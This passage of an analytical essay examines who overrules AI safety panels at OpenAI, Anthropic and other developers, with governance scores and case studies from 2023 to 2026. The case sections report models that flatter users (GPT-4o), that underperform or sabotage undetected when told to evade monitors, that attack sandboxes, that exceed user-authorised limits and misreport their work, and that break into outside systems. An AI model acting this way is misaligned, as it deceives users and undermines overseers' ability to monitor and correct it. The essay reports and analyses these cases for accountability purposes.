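If OpenAI's leadership releases a model whose safeguards the SAG found insufficient, the company should have the reports and the SAG's reasoning on file. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area, its reasoning for the release and any other deciding factors. It may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property.

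None of these duties depends on whether leadership took the advice. Leadership does not have to record why it rejected the recommendation, report the rejection to the SSC, or tell the public about it. OpenAI might choose to disclose all of this, but it could also publish an accurate list of reasons for the release without mentioning that the SAG had advised against it. An employee who had asked for the summary would notice the omission and could raise a concern under the company's internal reporting policy. But that policy covers possible violations of the framework and problems in carrying it out, and overruling the SAG isn't in itself a violation, because the framework gives leadership that power.

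OpenAI has accepted a stricter duty when it relaxes its safety requirements because of a competitor. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But it does not have to announce when it sets aside its own panel's advice on a particular model.

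OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, comes closer to a duty to explain. It also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn of damage. OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must document why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The record of those conditions is valuable to a forum after harm because it shows how the company thought its justification could fail. The SAG's recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so the company could probably write a satisfactory one without mentioning that the SAG disagreed.

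The 2026 framework assigns legal responsibility for compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not specify whether the board could stop a release. The framework refers to the 2025 text for details of who decides on deployment, and that text gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee, so a regulator would still have to ask who made a particular decision.

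OpenAI can also ask the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because new evidence changes the company's view of a model's safety. The SAG's chair should also work with leadership on an immediate response. This speeds up the handling of a warning, but OpenAI set no deadline for the SAG or leadership. An executive who wanted to release a model quickly would not need this emergency process, since executives can already act without the SAG.

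OpenAI's more recent description of the process is less definite about the panel's role. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it goes to customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas in the 2025 framework the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. The change may only be loose drafting, or the company may now make so many determinations that it sends the SAG only some of them. If so, whoever selects them has much influence over what the panel can object to.

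The quality of the SAG's advice also depends on the reports it receives. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The 2025 framework does not name the team or person who must write the Capabilities Report.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* links the decision to OpenAI's conclusion that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company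 had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical under the framework and linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September the company issued guidelines for one stage of training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so that framework may be separate from the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

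In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it reached that level, OpenAI described the safeguards in a post about the model but had not revised the general rules. This makes it harder for a panel, or anyone later judging leadership's decision, to point to a standard that predates the model.

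OpenAI's leadership also decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject as it can the SAG's other recommendations. The rules for changing the Frontier Governance Framework are stricter. OpenAI must present material updates to the SSC and the Irish board for oversight, and publish the changes with its justifications within 30 days. If OpenAI weakened that framework, outsiders could therefore see how, and read the company's stated reason.

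### The committee above the chief executive

Under the 2025 framework, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but the board has the power to reverse decisions. The SSC's position became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company that builds and sells the models, now called OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI made commitments to them in memoranda that month.

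Under those commitments, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety and security across the whole organisation. It can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may observe meetings of the Group's board, but may not be a director of the Group. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so on paper they cannot base a decision only on the losses that the company itself would bear.

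Kolter's separate position matters because the two boards overlap. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced the appointment of two business leaders, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both. A director on both boards who voted to halt a release would be stopping a product of a company they also direct. Kolter doesn't have that conflict, and as an observer he can still hear the Group's plans.

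In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and would be a non-voting observer on the OpenAI Group board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

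Sources differ on how far the SSC's authority goes. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. OpenAI's own framework gives that decision to the chief executive or a designee. Both descriptions could be loosely true, because the SSC can halt any release, which gives it the last word if it chooses to intervene. If the SSC had to approve each release, it would share responsibility for all of them. Under the current rules, however, a release can go ahead without any action by the SSC, and the committee can later claim that nobody told it there was a problem.

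Whether that claim succeeds depends on what the committee knew. The SSC can demand reports, but the framework does not require leadership to tell it when they reject the SAG's advice. A committee that waits for leadership to report problems could fail to use its power to halt a release in time, somewhat like the Swiss regulator that supervised Credit Suisse. A simple remedy would be for the SAG to send its recommendations to the SSC and leadership at the same time. The SSC could probably demand this already, under its power to require information.

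### The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff write a report on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide together whether the company may go ahead. The RSO is a senior member of staff responsible for making sure the policy is well designed and the company follows it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the role in 2024.

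The RSO is therefore both an adviser and one of two decision-makers. This makes it easy to say who was responsible, since an outsider can identify both people. But there may be no separate recommendation to compare with their decision, because the main internal critic helped make the decision. The policy has no tie-break for a disagreement between the two. The chief executive would presumably have more power, and a reluctant RSO would have to either agree or take the dispute to the board.

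If the two decide to proceed, they must first send their decision, the capability report, and any feedback from inside and outside the company to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Critical feedback should therefore reach both bodies before the release, even if neither asks for it. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule.

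The rule requires notice, but neither the board nor the Trust has to consent. The board could still use its ordinary authority over the chief executive to stop a release. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, which is a slow way to influence a decision due within a week. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO's conduct go to board members.

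In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which is built around documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. That month Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

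This changes what counts as an override. Under the old pledge, a chief executive who carried on without adequate safeguards would have broken the company's own policy, and anyone could have pointed that out. Now he may be able to do the same without breaking it, by pointing to a competitor. A forum would then have to find out how large Anthropic's lead was and who had estimated it, and most of that information belongs to the companies. The change also leaves the RSO with less to appeal to when he wants to stop something, though Anthropic might reasonably answer that a pledge it could not keep in a close race was worth little and that it is better to publish the real rule.

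### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Four other large developers wrote less about who does what. The table is based on their 2025 frameworks, which they may since have revised.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the company undertakes to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and draft a response plan | Internal bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a material risk to public safety that it has not mitigated |
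| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A "leadership team" | Nobody named | Information about its models, for example in model cards and research papers |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | A model's capabilities, evaluations and risk level |
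| xAI | "Risk owners" whom it intends to assign to particular risks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Evaluation results |

Microsoft has the clearest procedure of the four. Staff send its executive officers a written recommendation to deploy, in which they must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An officer who rejects it is being more cautious than the staff, and Microsoft describes no equivalent procedure for staff who want to recommend against deployment.

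The words "such as" in Google DeepMind's framework leave open which council approves a given plan. The company could name the right one after an incident, but outsiders could not have known beforehand whom to hold to account. Meta's term "leadership team" creates the same problem. Someone at each company must have the authority to overrule these decisions, if only the chief executive of the parent company, but the frameworks do not identify that person. None of the four companies commits to disclosing when it has rejected safety advice.

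### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from an earlier proposal to apply practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Governance covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, company culture and transparency.

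A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if the company does not mention the practice and 50% if the company describes a partial but structured approach. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific scores.

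| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve companies | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic's narrow overall lead comes from its governance score. It averages about 29% on the other three groups of criteria, compared with OpenAI's 33%. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) contributes to the governance score. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether leadership had received the panel's advice and how it responded.

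Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. A company that can edit a critical report before anyone else reads it may never have to reject it openly. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

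The last row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For governance, that score is 55 percentage points above the median, a larger gap than for any other group of criteria. Better tests for dangerous capabilities may require new science, but a company that wants a risk officer or an internal audit can look at how others have done it. These are among the easiest improvements to make, which suggests that companies without them lack willingness more than technical ability.

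The scores measure what a company has written in one document, so they can underrate a firm with good habits but a thin framework, or overrate one that ignores what it wrote. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic gets credit for having an RSO whether or not the RSO has ever stopped a release. The benchmark is also demanding, because the researchers compared a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their rules. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%.

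Some of the scores are now out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and left out a separate compliance framework that the company published in December 2025, because version 2.2 was more comprehensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out after the assessment, and its written justifications and 30-day change log would probably earn the company some credit for governance. Anthropic might now score lower on at least one criterion, which is having a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Its score of 50% on that criterion, the highest in the study and shared with three other companies, rested partly on its commitment to pause training.

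## What AI companies did with safety advice, 2023 to 2026

A company's framework specifies who may overrule a safety panel, but as of mid-November 2026 there appears to be no public case in which a company's formal panel advised against releasing a model and an executive overruled it. In the cases that are public, a company reportedly skipped the panel, set aside informal doubts, or announced a decision without disclosing the panel's advice. Most of these cases involve OpenAI, probably because a lawsuit and several former employees have revealed more about its internal affairs than is known about its competitors'.

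### Reviews that companies reportedly skipped

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

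If this is right, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice and bypassed the joint board. Bing's users in India, the people most exposed to the risk, could not have complained because they did not know about the test.

The Wall Street Journal had reported a similar disagreement in 2023. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead. The earlier case makes the account of the Indian test more believable, though the warning came from a business partner, not a safety panel.

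In a video deposition under oath, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that chief executive Sam Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she said "no". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times) quotes other recorded testimony in which she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

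The court heard this in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Musk owns a competing AI business, and Murati now runs one. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used her evidence, along with testimony from Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner, to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. The jury rejected the lawsuit, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but it did not have to decide whether Murati was right about the safety board. Her testimony is evidence of what Altman told her and of her belief that he knew it was false, but it does not by itself establish that the model skipped its review.

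Journalists have also reported a dispute over what Altman told OpenAI's own directors about the joint board's approvals. When the directors dismissed him in November 2023, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples publicly, and OpenAI reinstated him within days.

A false report of a panel's approval can do more damage than an open override. Altman had to answer to the directors, and a director who believes the panel approved a release has no reason to ask about it. An executive who says the lawyers cleared something also shifts part of the responsibility to people who may know nothing about it. Murati could have settled the matter quickly if OpenAI had required its legal team to put every such clearance in writing.

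### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of a company setting aside its own staff's doubts. It explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

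OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them on several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the results of the company's automated tests looked good, although none of the tests measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

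OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update, which it now says was "the wrong call". Two days of monitoring showed problems with the model's behaviour. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

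The decision was easier to defend at the time than that verdict suggests. A company that stopped every time a tester had a vague misgiving would release very little, and OpenAI could reverse this update within days. But a rollback can't undo the effects of advice that somebody has already acted on, and a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have done little harm.

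OpenAI also gave too much weight to the A/B test. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test even if it has become worse in other ways, such as by flattering users more. The users' approval was therefore weak evidence that the testers were wrong.

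Whether this was an override depends on how formal a recommendation has to be. The testers expressed unease but, according to OpenAI, did not advise against the launch, and the company's procedure gave them no way to block it. The tests that could block a launch mostly assessed risks from malicious users. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is staff impressions and the A/B results look good. This gives testers' doubts much more weight, but OpenAI did not say who would decide when those doubts were serious enough to stop a launch.

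OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It published its explanation on 2 May, a week after the rollout, in a blog post that gave readers no way to ask questions. The post explains what the testers thought, why OpenAI went ahead and what the company later regretted, but readers can't tell who made the decision because the post uses "we" throughout and names OpenAI as its author.

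### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, saying the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The large training run it had paused did not resume until 28 August.

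OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision. It had tested whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, could obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

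OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, also reports a setback in monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected too. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests where it had told Astra to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

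On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither post explains why a failure rate of 8.5% is low enough or how much weight OpenAI gave to the loss of monitoring, and neither mentions the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the SAG to review a release of this kind, so it probably did, but the posts don't confirm this. The SAG may have recommended the release as it happened, or it may have wanted more safeguards than leadership accepted. Leadership may also have gone ahead without its recommendation. The delays could even have been the SAG's idea, in which case OpenAI has left out an example of following the panel's advice.

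In late September, after Astra's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, though the two organisations ran different tests and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The report doesn't show that the release was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew on 3 September, but it gives a forum good reason to ask whether anyone on the SAG had doubted the company's own results.

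### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had authorised, or for telling them accurately what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

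Companies seldom withhold a model over safety concerns, though OpenAI was not the first to do so. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 because it was too good at finding software flaws, then released a version of it several months later.

OpenAI had a named executive, Jain, explain why it withheld the model. It had not done this for its decision on GPT-4o. But Jain did not say who had made the decision or whether the SAG had recommended it. In October, Tom Duff Gordon told British MPs that OpenAI withheld the model because it "didn't refuse enough", which sounds like a different fault from the one Jain described. The two statements may be compatible, since a model that oversteps its authority has in a sense failed to refuse. The MPs could have checked whether they were if OpenAI had published the SAG's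 recommendation, or even a summary of it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding back Astra 6.1 but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a trailing competitor has a strong incentive to ignore its own safety concerns. Jackson adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models during development, and apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

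In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks if anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. The focus on Altman makes this less persuasive as a general argument, because it suggests that a more trustworthy chief executive would solve the problem, whereas Jackson's point about incentives applies to any chief executive.

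Other critics ask for less than Jackson does. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC, in remarks that KBC republished, that independent, government-approved regulators should monitor and verify safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent testing by bodies such as the AI Security Institute "critical". A company could still make the decision under either proposal, but outsiders would know more about it. Jackson's proposal would take the decision away from the company, and a minister or regulator would then have to answer for it.

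David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic". A better argument for leaving the decision with the companies is that they know their models best and that a slow or timid regulator could keep useful systems from the public for years.

I think Jackson's argument is strong for decisions to release and weak for decisions to withhold. A company that withholds an unsafe product bears most of the loss itself and needs no regulator's permission to do so, whereas releasing the product puts much of the risk on other people. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore an odd case to base the argument on. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to be both Critical and safe enough, would have supported it better.

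### Why no overruled panel is on record

None of these cases is the straightforward one, in which a panel writes "do not release" and an executive releases anyway.

| Case | Known advice against it | Who decided, as far as the public knows | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI reportedly objected; the joint board had not cleared it | Microsoft | Press reports |
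| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers' informal unease | OpenAI, "we" | The company's own account, including the testers' doubts |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None | OpenAI, "we" | Test results and a conclusion |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in 2026 | Any advice is unpublished | OpenAI, with reasons from its head of safety systems | Short public statements |

Safety panels work in private, so the public can't tell whether executives always follow their recommendations. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

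An example with invented figures shows why the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that executives did not overrule their safety panels. Suppose executives at the leading companies had overruled their panels five times, and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none would have become public is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Someone who initially thought five overrides and no overrides were equally likely should lower the probability of five only from 50% to about 44%. If each case instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability of five would fall to about 3%.

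The chance of disclosure is unknown but probably closer to the lower figure, especially for recent decisions. The stories about the Indian test and Altman's statement to Murati came out years later, through journalists' sources and a lawsuit. An override in the summer of 2026 might not become public until 2029, if at all.

Overrides may also be rare. When a panel objects, an executive can hold the model back, add safeguards and ask again until the panel agrees. The panel has then done its job, and the company has no rejected recommendation. But a panel that expects to be overruled might soften its advice before writing it down, which would also leave no rejected recommendation. Only the earlier drafts and the minutes would show which had happened.

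Once a year, the SSC could publish how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had delayed, and how often leadership had departed from the SAG's recommendation. Publishing these figures would not reveal technical secrets. In a year with only two or three major releases, people might guess which model a figure referred to, but by then the model would usually be on the market.

### The position of those who advise

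Changes to the teams that produce the evidence can affect a panel's advice before anyone rejects it. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job focused on AI reasoning. His team was responsible for tracking catastrophic risks from advanced models. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* puts the move less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work. The timing is suggestive at most, since companies often move senior staff and the senators' letter came after the move.

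Two years later OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the preparedness team still existed. But as Constantin explains, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI said the leaders for each area all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

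OpenAI can reasonably say that a specialist in biology will assess biological risks better than a generalist. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. Accountability depends largely on whether someone still has to combine the separate assessments and sign the result. If that person is Jain, outsiders at least know whom to ask. But Jain would then both oversee the evidence on a model's risks and explain the company's decisions about it, and might find it awkward to say publicly that a decision went against the evidence.

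The most serious dispute about OpenAI's advisers began around 1 October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on evaluating whether models were aligned and whether people could still monitor them.

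OpenAI's first public explanation for firing the three researchers was that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they say they acted within the company's norms at the time.

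Korbak says a manager told him in person that OpenAI was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

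Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders denied this in a note on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. The company did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters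 private.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. In OpenAI's favour, it had already published the researchers' main concern, the decline in its ability to monitor its models, when it released Astra, so dismissing them would have done little to hide it. The researchers can reply that their work went further than publishing test results, since Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies not to build models that are harder to monitor. They also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, which makes it harder to know which rule he could have broken. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may be dismissed for breaking a rule when managers would have overlooked the same breach by someone less troublesome.

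None of this was an override of a panel, but OpenAI accepted only part of the letter's recommendation. Korbak and colleagues wrote that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with anything that makes their models harder to monitor. OpenAI agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but did not promise to hold back if other companies refused. Both texts are public, so outsiders can compare the recommendation with the response, which they cannot do for the SAG's advice on Astra.

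The dismissals could also discourage staff from giving safety advice in the future. Wang warned her former colleagues that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and will continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. Even if that is true, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which contacts with an outside evaluator could get them dismissed. Cautious employees may therefore say less, and the SAG would then learn less of what staff know.

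The researchers had written to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, but the public reply of 9 October came from its research leaders, part of the management whose decision was in dispute. The SSC is better placed to resolve the matter. It could ask for the investigation file and say publicly whether the evidence supports the company's stated reasons, without revealing private details about the three. It could also ask OpenAI to write down what staff may tell an outside evaluator, as the researchers had requested.

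## Government AI testing bodies and the officials who receive their findings

AI companies keep most of their safety panels' advice private, but governments have their own bodies that test advanced models or advise on them. The European Union has a panel of 60 outside scientists that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In all three places, the company normally decides whether to release a model. An official who receives a bad finding has to decide what the government will do about it, if it can do anything.

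| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | The scientific panel; the AI Office can also run its own evaluation | The AI Security Institute, if the company gives it access | CAISI, if the company agrees |
| Who may act on the finding | The Commission, through the AI Office | No minister has a specific power to stop a release | Unclear, since several parts of the executive have acted |
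| Must anyone explain inaction? | Not under the panel's rules | No | No |
| Who can challenge inaction? | The European Parliament can ask questions; the panel has no appeal | Parliament, if it learns of the finding | Congress, if it learns of the finding |

### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for a renewable two-year term. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most work in universities, according to the Commission. Panel members are not allowed to work for an AI developer, unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

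The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do this without proof if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law presumes a model has the high capabilities behind systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

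*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to approve an alert, which takes 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. It then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The Office can demand information from the company, evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. If the Office decides not to use these powers, it "shall close" the alert.

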